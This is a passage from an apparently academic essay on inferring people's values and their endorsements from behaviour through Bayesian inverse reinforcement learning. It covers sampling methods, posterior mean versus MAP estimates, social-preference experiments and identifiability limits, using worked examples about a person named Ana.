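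A learner can also find biases that don't exist. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted a popular model of human learning to an artificial agent that learned by Bayes' rule and had no biases. The fitted model still showed the positivity and confirmation biases that researchers commonly report in people. The agent adjusted its estimates less and less as evidence accumulated, whereas the fitted model's learning rate was constant.

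### Behaviour that bears on endorsement

All of these models separate what a person values from how the person fails to get it, but the researcher decides which desires count as failures. Alice may be happy with her weakness for doughnuts. The learner can infer whether she approves of it only if her approval changes the probability of something she does.

One way is to assume that disapproval affects choices made in advance more than choices made in the moment. Ana's liking for bacon has a weight of 0.6, her wish to be slim 0.5, and her disapproval of the liking 0.4. Suppose she ignores the disapproval at breakfast but subtracts it in full from the weight of the liking when she orders groceries. If α = 5 and only these two values matter, she chooses bacon at breakfast 62% of the time and orders it 18% of the time. Without the disapproval, she would also order it 62% of the time. One grocery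 order without bacon therefore multiplies the odds that she disapproves by 0.82/0.38, or about 2.2.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) makes a similar assumption about films and videos. Each item has some enrichment u, which is what the viewer really wants, and some temptation v. Viewers choose items by the score λu + (1 − λ)v, and rate them afterwards by the same formula with a larger λ, which gives enrichment more weight.

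Suppose λ is 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating. A documentary with u = 8 and v = 2 scores 3.5 when the viewer chooses and 6.5 when they rate it. A cat video with u = 2 and v = 8 scores 6.5 and 3.5, so the viewer watches the cat video but rates the documentary higher. A learner given the scores and both values of λ could recover u and v. If the two values of λ were swapped, it would infer that the cat video was enriching and the documentary was the temptation. Anwar and colleagues think people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and in their study of real film ratings they assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings.

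People also restrict their own future choices. They keep no junk food at home, or leave their credit cards behind when they go to a casino. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a theory on such choices between menus. Lecture notes from Columbia University give the value of a menu A as

U(A) = max over p in A of [u(p) + v(p)] − max over q in A of v(q)

where u is long-run utility and v is temptation. In the notes' example, salad has u = 4 and v = 0, fish has 2 and 1, and a burger has 1 and 4. A menu with only salad is worth 4. Adding the burger lowers this to 5 − 4 = 1, because the person now eats the burger. Adding fish instead lowers it to 4 − 1 = 3, although the person still eats the salad, because resisting the fish takes effort. So someone might pay to remove an option they would never have chosen, whereas Beth has no reason to avoid a doughnut shop she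 can walk past.

*Eliciting temptation and self control through menu choices* (2018) looked for such people in a laboratory, where the temptation was to read a story during a tedious task. Judging by the menus they chose, a quarter to a third of participants belonged to this group. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests offering people a choice between binding themselves and keeping their options open. Those who know they are prone to temptation should prefer to bind themselves, while those who are merely unsure about the future should prefer to keep their options open.

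Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members either $80 outright or $80 only if they visited at least a certain number of times in four weeks. The conditional offer's only advantage was that it gave people a reason to go, yet 64% chose it when it required 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Widespread disapproval of laziness could explain these choices, but not why 27 to 34% also gave up the certain $80 for a payment that required them to go *less* often. About half of those who chose a conditional offer to go more also chose one to go less, and choosing a conditional offer was not positively related to separate measures of self-control problems. The researchers suggest that many people misjudged the offers, and mention social pressure as another possible influence. A choice to restrict one's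 options is therefore weaker evidence of a disowned desire than the theory implies.

Regret and self-criticism are more direct evidence, but, like Ana's "I wish I didn't", they don't always mean that a person disowns the desire. Self-criticism, for example, takes little effort, and people often voice it in front of others. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures endorsement by whether a person, looking back, would rather have changed what happened. It notes that choosing how to elicit this judgement, and what to treat as open to revision, involves normative commitments. Ana's advice to others is less likely to be swayed by her own appetite, because she doesn't get to eat their breakfast. If she urges a friend with the same appetite to fight it, that is some evidence that she disowns her own, though she may just be repeating what people usually advise.

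Hesitation may also be informative. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tested learners on the choices of people with conflicting priorities. In the worst case, the learned rule's choice lost 17 to 39% of the possible range of utility, depending on how the people settled their conflicts. A learner that could use their indecision learned faster.

### Ana cancels the bacon

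Suppose three hypotheses about Ana each have a prior probability of 1/3: she endorses her appetite for bacon, she disowns it, or she has no objection to it and only wants to look disciplined. Under all three, she eats bacon with probability 0.8 when it is in the house, so observing her breakfasts for a year leaves each hypothesis at 1/3.

Now she pays her grocery service a small fee to stop delivering bacon, and her household knows about it. Suppose the probability of this is 0.05 if she endorses the appetite and 0.5 under each of the other hypotheses. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.05, gives posterior probabilities of 0.048 for endorsement and 0.476 for each of the others. The learner can nearly rule out that she endorses her appetite, but it can't tell disapproval from concern for appearances.

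Later she does the same thing in secret. Suppose the probabilities are now 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05, since a secret payment impresses nobody. Multiplying and rescaling gives about 0.01, 0.88 and 0.11, so the learner concludes that she probably disowns the appetite.

This conclusion depends on the last three numbers, which are guesses. The table shows the final probabilities under other guesses.

| Assumption about the payments | Endorses | Disowns | Wants to look disciplined |
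|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| She half expects someone to find out, so the last number is 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| She also wants to look disciplined to herself, so it is 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People who disown an appetite seldom act without support, so the middle number is 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| People often pay by mistake, so every 0.05 becomes 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

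The last row is the most worrying because 0.3 is about the share of gym members who accepted a contract to exercise less. The calculation also treats the two payments as independent, given her attitude. If she made the second by ticking the same box out of habit, the learner could infer much less from it.

The conclusion depends as much on which hypotheses are considered as on the probabilities assigned to them. Ana may be content with her appetite and cancel the bacon for the sake of her husband, whose doctor has advised him against it and who would object if he knew. If this explanation has the same prior probability as each of the other three and predicts the two payments as well as disapproval does, the probability that she disapproves of her appetite falls from 0.88 to 0.47.

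## Computing the posterior, and what experiments have recovered

The calculation about Ana's cancelled bacon took a few multiplications because there were only a few hypotheses, and the probability of each action under each one was given. A learner that starts from reward functions has to compute those probabilities. The noisily rational rule needs the Q-value of each action, which assumes that the person acts optimally afterwards. To find the Q-values, the learner has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function, working out the best action in every state.

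The number of candidates also grows very fast with the number of values. If each value can have ten possible weights, and each endorsement is positive, negative or absent, Ana's three values give 10³ × 3⁶ = 729,000 candidates. At a thousandth of a second per planning problem, the learner needs about 12 minutes. Ten values give about 10⁵³ candidates, too many for any computer to check.

### Sampling instead of listing

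Markov chain Monte Carlo methods estimate the posterior without going through the full list of candidates. A sampler moves at random from candidate to candidate, following a rule that makes the time it spends at each one proportional to that candidate's posterior probability. If Ana cares more about being slim than about bacon in 70% of the samples, the learner estimates a probability of 0.7 that she does.

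Ramachandran and Amir call their sampler PolicyWalk. It works on a grid of reward functions, each with one number per state:

1. Start at a random reward function R and find its optimal policy π.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random. Call it R′.
3. Check whether π is still optimal for R′. If it isn't, work out the new optimal policy, starting from π.
4. Divide the posterior probability of R′ by that of R. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to R′. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay at R.
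5. Record the current reward function and go back to step 2.

The rule in step 4 produces the right proportions. In the vase example, the odds of "centre" against "anywhere" were 3 to 1 after one demonstration. The sampler always accepts a move from "anywhere" to "centre", and accepts the reverse move one time in three. Once it spends three quarters of its time at "centre", it moves equally often in each direction, since 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 × 1, and the proportions stay the same.

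Step 3 saves most of the computation. Under a fixed policy, the total reward a person can expect is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so it is quick to recompute when the rewards change. When a small change in the rewards alters the optimal policy, the new policy is usually close to the old one and takes only a few steps to find.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of moves the sampler needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, while the number of points on the grid grows exponentially. The proof requires the rewards to shrink as the number of states grows. They defend this condition by noting that scaling all the rewards down leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But if α stays fixed, smaller rewards also make the modelled person choose more randomly, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the sampler is fast in a large problem where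 the person chooses reliably.

In tests on simulated agents in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the sampler's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. Some agents had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the best policy, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

### When the average contradicts the behaviour

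A sampler produces thousands of reward functions, but a user often wants just one. Ramachandran and Amir take the posterior mean, the average of the samples, because it has the smallest expected squared error. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that the mean can imply behaviour that contradicts the evidence.

Their example has five states in a row, s1 to s5. One action, "advance", moves the person one state right with probability 0.6 and one state left with probability 0.4. The other, "return", always leads to s1. The true reward is 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and zero in between, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the best policy is to advance from every state. The learner observes the person following this policy. It is given the three middle rewards and must estimate the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. Under the posterior mean rewards, the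 best action in s1 was "return", even with a prior centred on the true rewards. With a uniform prior, "return" was best in both s1 and s2.

Solving the planning problem shows why. If a person who tries to move past either end of the row stays put, advancing from s1 is best only when the reward there is less than about 26% of the reward in s5. The noisily rational model leaves some probability on reward functions that break this condition, because a person with one of them might have advanced by mistake. Suppose the learner gives 70% probability to the true rewards, 0.1 in s1 and 1 in s5, and 30% to 0.8 and 0.6. The averages are 0.31 and 0.88, and 0.31 is 35% of 0.88. Returning is therefore best under the average rewards, although the learner thinks it 70% likely that advancing is best for the person. This can't happen if all the reward functions being averaged make the observed behaviour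 optimal, because the conditions for a policy to be optimal are linear inequalities, and any average of solutions is also a solution.

Choi and Kim recommend the single most probable reward function, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They compared it with the posterior mean in grid worlds with a simulated expert, using the same likelihood for both. With the correct prior, the MAP estimate led to better behaviour in all four comparisons and was slightly closer to the true weights. With an even prior, it led to better behaviour in three of the four but was further from the true weights in all of them. In the smallest problem, for example, its policy fell short of the expert's by 0.13, compared with 1.38 for the mean, but its distance from the true weights was 4.45, compared with 3.27. Distance from the true weights matters more when the goal is to learn what a person values.

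There is also a good reason to use the mean, since Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward function has the highest expected reward over the posterior. In the example with two candidates, a helper that trusted its probabilities would be right to return to s1, because being wrong about the 30% case would lose more reward.

That argument concerns what to do for a person, and the mean can still describe the person poorly. If a learner thinks Ana is equally likely to fully approve of her taste for bacon (+1) or fully disapprove of it (−1), her average endorsement is 0. That value describes someone with no attitude toward her own taste, like Frankfurt's wanton addict, which the learner has ruled out. The MAP estimate would give one of the two attitudes and leave out the other, even though both are equally likely.

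Endorsements also complicate choosing actions, because the proof relies on total reward being a weighted sum. Suppose Ana likes bacon with weight 0.6, and there is an even chance that she has a disapproval of weight 1 that subtracts in full. Under Armstrong's rule that weights can't fall below zero, bacon's weight is either 0 or 0.6, for an average of 0.3. If the learner averaged the disapproval first, it would get 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The learner therefore has to combine the values within each sample and average only at the end.

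### Social values in a game

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, fitted a Bayesian model to human choices, but the learner in the model is a person trying to work out what someone else values. In the game their participants played, a chooser picks one of two allocations, such as 5 points for the chooser and 1 for the other player, or 4 points each. The other player only predicts the choice.

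The modelled observer assigns a probability to each possible combination of the chooser's weights and updates these probabilities after every choice. With nine possible levels for each of seven parameters, a full grid has 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. Stanley and colleagues replaced the grid with a much smaller random sample of combinations and reweighted it after each choice. In tests with one to nine parameters, the sample's results correlated with the full grid's at above 0.99.

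In the first experiment, 83 people each made 160 predictions about the choices of four computer characters with fixed values. One character, for instance, weighted both players' payoffs equally, and another wanted to gain points and wanted the other player to lose them. Stanley and colleagues scored each model of the participants by its total log loss on their predictions, where lower is better. The Bayesian model scored 5,811. The best of more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few fixed types scored about 8,470, which is little better than chance, since giving every prediction a probability of one half would score about 9,200. The Bayesian score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.65 for what a participant predicted. This is decent evidence that people form graded estimates of each other's motives, at least with this much practice.

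The second experiment measured human values directly. In it, 73 students played against one another, alternating between the two roles, with random payoffs from 1 to 5 points. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions and chose one with four weights and three exponents. Without the exponents, a simplified version is

U = a x + b y − c max(y − x, 0) − d max(x − y, 0)

where x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other player's. The weights a and b stand for self-interest and altruism, c for "envy" (a dislike of being behind) and d for "guilt" (a dislike of being ahead). The average estimates were 0.68, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.26. With those weights, 5 points against 1 is worth 2.41 and 4 points each is worth 2.92, so a chooser with almost no altruism still tends to share.

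Nobody knows the students' true weights, so Stanley and colleagues tested the method on simulated choosers who played 60 games each. The correlation between true and estimated parameters was 0.97 for a model with one parameter, 0.63 for the chosen model with seven, and 0.44 for a model with nine. Within the chosen model, the correlation was 0.86 for altruism and 0.60 for guilt, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents. A different formula, based on gains and losses around the middle payoff of 3 points, fitted 37 of the 73 students better. The chosen formula still achieved about 95% of the possible improvement over chance, so it predicts choices well, but its estimates of any one student's weights are less reliable.

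The method takes the payoffs as known and assumes that choosers care only about who gets what. The second assumption may not hold here, because the players could meet again. A third of them put a negative weight on the other player's payoff, which could be spite or a way to punish someone they expected to face later. The estimates of the students' own weights are also single best fits, not posterior distributions.

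The model does not include endorsement. Its "guilt" parameter measures only how much a player dislikes having more than the other player, not whether they disapprove of their own greed, and Stanley and colleagues call the label a misnomer. A student could have a high value for it and still be content with being selfish.

### Learning what a named value means

Unlike the points weighted in that game, a value such as "professionalism" needs interpretation. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a program that first learns what each named value means in a given setting, as a separate reward function, and then learns how much weight each agent gives it. They use "value system" to mean an agent's ranking of the options, which they represent by these weights.

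They illustrate the idea with two routes across a city. The short route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the routes at −5.6 and −5.4 and takes the highway, even though it is less efficient. The weights also depend on the units. If efficiency were measured in units that made every score ten times as large, the same driver's weight on it would be a tenth as large.

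The program learns the meanings from pairs of action sequences. Each pair comes with a number for how much better one sequence serves a particular value than the other, and the program trains a neural network to reproduce those numbers. To learn an agent's weights, it starts from a guess, predicts how an agent with those weights would behave, compares the prediction with the agent's actual behaviour and adjusts the guess.

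Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose values they knew. In one setting, firefighters balance professionalism against saving lives no matter what. Using the meanings it had learned, the program ranked about 99% of test pairs correctly, and its estimated weights were within 0.002 of the truth. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. For one driver, whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It gave some weight to sustainability, which this driver didn't care about, because faster roads also tend to use less fuel.

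The conditions were close to ideal. The program was given the values that mattered, which were defined the same way for every agent. Agents chose by those values alone, except to break ties, and none could want less of a value. The numbers in the comparisons came directly from the true reward functions, and the program estimated the weights from each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. The program returns one set of weights with no measure of uncertainty, and it can't represent an agent that disapproves of one of its own weights.

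### Several value systems in one society

People differ, but a learner may have too little information about each person to treat everyone separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) sorts people into groups and gives every member of a group the same weights, whereas a hierarchical prior lets each person differ from the group average.

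Each simulated agent compares pairs of action sequences, saying which one better serves each value and which one it prefers overall. The program then alternates between two steps. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best match its answers, and then adjusts the groups' weights and the shared meanings of the values to fit the new assignment. As it learns, it asks the agents about further sequences, which it generates by acting on its current estimates. It prefers solutions with a low value of

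(1 − accuracy) / (1 + separation)

where accuracy is the share of the agents' overall preferences that their group's weights predict, and separation is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. The denominator discourages splitting the society into groups that are nearly identical.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran the program ten times in each of two settings. The smaller setting, a firefighter world, had 15 agents with five different sets of weights. The program found four groups in eight runs and five in the other two, and it correctly predicted 97% of the overall preferences it had not trained on. In a driving world with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, it found only four to six groups but still predicted 91%. However, its learned meaning of comfort matched 75% of the agents' own judgements.

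Similar weights lead to similar preferences, so the formula is partly meant to merge some of the 14 sets. But this also means that 91% accuracy is weak evidence about how many value systems a society contains. The program assigns each agent to a single group, so an agent with unusual weights gets those of the nearest group. Because the assignment has no probability attached, the result doesn't show when the fit is poor.

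Like the study of individuals, the program starts with a list of the relevant values and assumes near-agreement on what they mean. The researchers had created the agents, so they could check the results against the true weights. None of the questions put to the agents concerns endorsement, so an agent that gave comfort more weight than it thought right would answer exactly like one that was happy with its priorities.

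### The distance to the full proposal

None of these experiments infers whether people approve of their own values, and the researchers could check their estimates against the truth only when the chooser was artificial. The full proposal also involves estimating more numbers: nine weights and endorsements for Ana's three values, and a hundred for ten values. In Stanley and colleagues' simulations, nine parameters were already too many to estimate well from 60 choices. Their parameters were of a different kind, so the 0.44 doesn't apply directly here, but all of them affected the choices in the game, whereas Ana's attitude to her appetite may have no effect on what she eats for breakfast.

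A sensible next experiment would use simulated people whose endorsements the researchers had chosen. The learner would see their breakfasts and grocery orders and try to infer which values each person disowns. This would show whether a sampler can handle endorsement structures and how much data it needs. It would show much less about real people, because the researchers would also have chosen how disapproval affects a grocery order.

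## What behaviour cannot reveal when the choice model is known

No amount of data can distinguish between two hypotheses that give every possible observation the same probability. Their odds stay at the prior odds, as they did for the vase in the centre and the vase above the cup.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong illustrates this with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could change the odds between the two theories. Occam's razor favours Einstein's, but the choice has no practical importance because both give the same predictions. Preferences are different because two sets of them can predict the same behaviour and still lead to vastly different outcomes if an AI system maximises them.

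Some of this ambiguity arises because we don't know how rational the person is. But even if we knew exactly how a person turns values into choices, their behaviour wouldn't fully determine their values.

### Different rewards, same choices

Adding 5 to the reward at every step of an endless process doesn't change a person's behaviour, because they collect the extra 5 whatever they do. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it makes a noisily rational person choose the best option more reliably. Halving α cancels this effect, so a learner can find the scale of the rewards only if it knows α.

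Potential shaping is harder to spot. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Ana has a day off. She can go to the library, or to the park and from there to the beach or a café. Her day ends at the library, the beach or the café, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the park and 0 everywhere else.

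| Step | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to library | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Home to park | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Park to beach | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Park to café | 4 | −10 | −6 |

Going to the park and then the beach is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under R′. With α = 1, a noisily rational Ana sets out for the park 38% of the time under either reward function. Once there, she prefers the beach to the café by 6 units under either. But under R she wants to reach the beach and is indifferent to the park, while under R′ she loves arriving at the park, is indifferent to the beach and hates the café.

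The general reason is that the extra terms cancel along any route:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … = −Φ(s0)

What remains depends only on where the person starts, which no choice can change.

A helper that shares Ana's discount factor gives the same advice under R and R′. If it instead treats her impatience as a bias, as Evans and colleagues did with Alice, it counts later rewards in full. The trip to the beach is then worth 10 under R, which is more than the library's 9.5. Under R′ the trip is worth 9, so the helper recommends the library.

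Chance outcomes allow another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a café sells a mystery breakfast, which is bacon half the time and porridge the other half. Ana may value each dish at 4, or bacon at 8 and porridge at 0. The average is 4 either way, so if she can never order either dish separately, her orders can't show which is true. Toast, worth 5 to her, is the better choice in both cases. Then the café starts putting bacon in 90% of the boxes. The mystery breakfast is still worth 4 if she values both dishes equally, but if she values only the bacon, it is worth 7.2 and is now better than toast.

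Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these are the only two ambiguities when the person is noisily rational and the learner knows α, the discount factor and how actions lead to outcomes. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping in which Φ is the same everywhere. The result also holds for a common variant of the noisily rational model in which the person seeks reward but prefers to vary their choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for this variant to much more general sets of states and actions, and notes that rewards for events that never occur also remain undetermined.

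The ambiguity is larger if the person always chooses optimally. The learner can see that bacon is best but not how much better it is than porridge. A noisily rational person reveals the difference by how often they make mistakes. Their behaviour therefore determines the correct ranking of all policies in the environment where the learner observed them, while an optimal person's behaviour usually determines only which policies are best there.

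This guarantee no longer holds when the environment or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite ways. Whatever the true reward function is, some pairs of reward functions that fit the behaviour have a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment. This is true however small the change is, except that changing the discount factor makes no difference if the person's actions never affect what happens next.

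### Small errors in the choice model

The learner's choice model is never exactly right, and some errors matter much more than others. Skalse and Abate show that a learner using the noisily rational model with the wrong α still recovers the correct ranking of policies, because the error only rescales the rewards. Any other error in that model can make the ranking wrong. If the learner needs to know only which policies are optimal, it can learn them from anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A learner that assumes people are perfectly optimal can't tolerate any error.

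By contrast, an arbitrarily small error about the discount factor or about where actions lead can put the learned reward function about 0.5 from the true one, which is close to having no relation to it.

Ana's day off shows how this can happen. With Φ = 1,000 at the park, R′ gives her 900 for reaching the park and −990 for going on to the beach. At γ = 0.9 the trip is still worth 900 − 891 = 9. At γ = 0.89 it is worth 8.9 under R but 900 − 881.1 = 18.9 under R′. Changing γ by 0.01 therefore makes the park far better than the library under R′, although the library is still better under R. With a larger Φ, a smaller change in γ would produce the same reversal.

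Skalse and Abate also prove that if the policy changes smoothly with the reward function, as it does for noisily rational people, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can make the learner infer nearly the opposite of what the person wants. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such people may be rare. Someone who barely prefers bacon to porridge behaves much like someone who barely prefers porridge, and mistaking one for the other would usually do little harm.

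These results describe the worst case over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that no rule for picking one reward function from those that fit can succeed for every possible person, unless the ambiguity was harmless to begin with. A Bayesian learner only needs to do well for probable people, and a sensible prior would assign very low probability to a person who gains 900 from reaching a park and loses 990 by walking on to the beach. To help, the prior must make the misleading alternatives improbable, because even a learner that knows the true reward function is ordinary can otherwise settle on a strange one that fits equally well.

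### The unused gym membership

The usual theorems assume a constant discount factor, but people seem to discount hyperbolically. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

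A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Someone with quite different values can behave exactly like the naive person. Suppose someone likes being a gym member, so that buying the membership has a reward of 1, exercising −1.5 and the benefits 1. At the start, joining with no intention of exercising is worth 1 to this person. After joining, exercising is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1. Both figures are the same as the naive person's, so noisy versions of the two would join and skip the gym equally often. But without discounting, exercising after joining is worth 14 to the naive person and −0.5 to the one who likes being a member. A helper that tried to cure weakness of will by getting them both to exercise would therefore benefit the naive person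 and harm the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment that must eventually end, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under a constant discount factor. The exception is when the person's discounting over the first step matches that factor.

### More environments and more people

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about rewards. Representational unidentifiability arises when reward functions differ only in scale and zero point. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for the same four states produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment, and Amin and Singh regard them as two descriptions of the same incentives. Experimental unidentifiability arises when behaviour in the environments observed so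 far fits several reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also like another square, y, and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. By moving the walls, an experimenter can discover that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

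Amin and Singh give a reward of zero everywhere as another explanation that no experiment can exclude, because it makes all behaviour optimal. A Bayesian learner can find evidence against this explanation if it assumes that an indifferent person chooses at random. Such a person would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of choosing one particular option out of three ten times in a row.

If the experimenter can build any environment, a few experiments are enough to place every state on a scale from 0 (the agent's least preferred) to 1 (its most preferred). The experimenter offers the agent choices between pairs of states, discards the losers and repeats until only the best state remains, then finds the worst in the same way. For each other state, the experimenter offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.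 If Ana likes bacon most and toast least, and is indifferent between porridge and a gamble with a 40% chance of bacon and a 60% chance of toast, then porridge lies 40% of the way from toast to bacon. Many of these tests can run in one environment, so about 20 experiments would place 100 states on the scale to within 0.01.

The method assumes that the agent is optimal and that reward depends only on the state. If Ana's rewards depend only on where she arrives, a direct bus from home to the beach would let her choice distinguish R from R′, because arriving at the beach would be worth 10 under R and 0 under R′. But if the reward for arriving at the beach can also depend on where she came from, the shaping formula gives the bus ride a reward of 10 under R′ too, and her choice doesn't distinguish R from R′.

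Real experimenters have fewer options. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. The best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 on the square whose reward it estimated least accurately. Their alternative chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. They prove that this method needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

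A learner can also observe several people who share a reward function. Suppose Ana's twin has the same values but a discount factor of 0.5. The trip to the beach is then worth 5 to her under R and 9 under R′. If the library is worth 9.5 to her, she sets out for the park 1% of the time under R and 38% under R′, so the learner could tell which is right by watching her on a few days off.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when this works. For each person and state, the learner has one unknown, the total reward that person can expect from then on. Because the two people share a reward function, each action in each state gives one equation linking these unknowns. With n states, the learner needs 2n − 1 independent equations to determine the rewards up to a constant. Ana's breakfasts have four states and three actions, so two people give 12 equations, more than the seven required. But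 if breakfast doesn't affect the next morning, the equations for bacon, porridge and toast repeat one another, so at most four are independent.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what anyone does, observing more people can't identify the reward function. Nobody chooses between sunny and rainy days, so people's choices can't show how much they like sunshine. This may not matter much for a helper that can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward function that fits two people leads to the best policy in a third environment, even if it isn't the true reward function.

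*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a finite number of imperfect demonstrators can rule out every reward function that is wrong by more than a chosen margin. The result also assumes that the demonstrators have exactly the same values, which is a harder condition for people to meet.

### Choosing among the remaining rewards

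Researchers often pick one reward function by convention, for example by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two such conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats the chosen reward function as one representative of a class of equivalent reward functions. Setting the reward of toast to zero on both rushed and calm mornings gives a unique answer, but it doesn't show that Ana enjoys toast equally on both.

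*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) relies on assumptions about what reward functions are like. It studies people whose rewards may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse. With four possible states over thirty mornings, for example, there are 120 reward values to infer instead of four.

One assumption Shehab and colleagues make is that rewards seldom change. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending the current period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour in it. When that becomes impossible, it starts a new period. They prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in a reasonable time. Their other assumption is that a few features, which the learner doesn't know in advance, can express the rewards at every time. Finding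 the smallest set of features is harder, so they solve an easier approximation.

Both assumptions act loosely as priors because they favour one explanation over others, though they don't assign it a probability. They can lead to the correct explanation if the person's values are stable or simple. If Ana's priorities shift every weekend, the explanation with the fewest changes may fit her behaviour perfectly and still be wrong.

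### Endorsements that never affect a choice

None of these theorems deals with endorsement, but the same reasoning applies. If two candidate value systems differ only in whether Ana disapproves of her taste for bacon, and her disapproval would never affect anything she does, then her behaviour cannot change the odds between them.

An endorsement can affect every choice and still be impossible to detect from behaviour. Suppose Ana's liking for bacon has a weight of 0.6 and her disapproval always subtracts 0.4. She will behave exactly like someone who likes bacon with a weight of 0.2 and has no objection to it. The earlier example of her grocery orders avoided this problem by assuming that disapproval counts when she orders food but not when she eats it. Like moving the walls of a maze, comparing the two situations can separate her liking from her disapproval, but only if that assumption is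 true.

Amin and Singh hold that reward functions aren't really different if they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. This view is harder to accept for endorsements. A woman who silently regrets her appetite seems to differ from one who is at ease with it, even if they always act alike. Someone might reply that an attitude which could never influence any choice, remark or effort isn't really disapproval. Frankfurt's unwilling addict doesn't settle this disagreement, because he tries everything to get free, so his disapproval does affect his behaviour.

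A more common case is probably disapproval that would affect only choices the person never faces. Ana might gladly take a pill that removed her taste for bacon, but no such pill exists. Someone deciding whether to develop one would want to know this, but couldn't learn it from what she eats for breakfast.

The prior determines what the learner concludes about endorsements like these. In the earlier example with thirty values, the prior made the learner 95% sure that at least one of the other 29 disapproved of Ana's liking for bacon. If such disapprovals never affect what she does, no amount of observed behaviour will correct that figure.

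## What behaviour cannot reveal when the person's rationality is unknown

Shaping and mystery breakfasts can mislead even a learner that knows exactly how a person turns values into choices. No learner knows this about a human being, so a learner trying to find out what Ana wants must also decide which of her choices are mistakes. Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes this as separating the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part.

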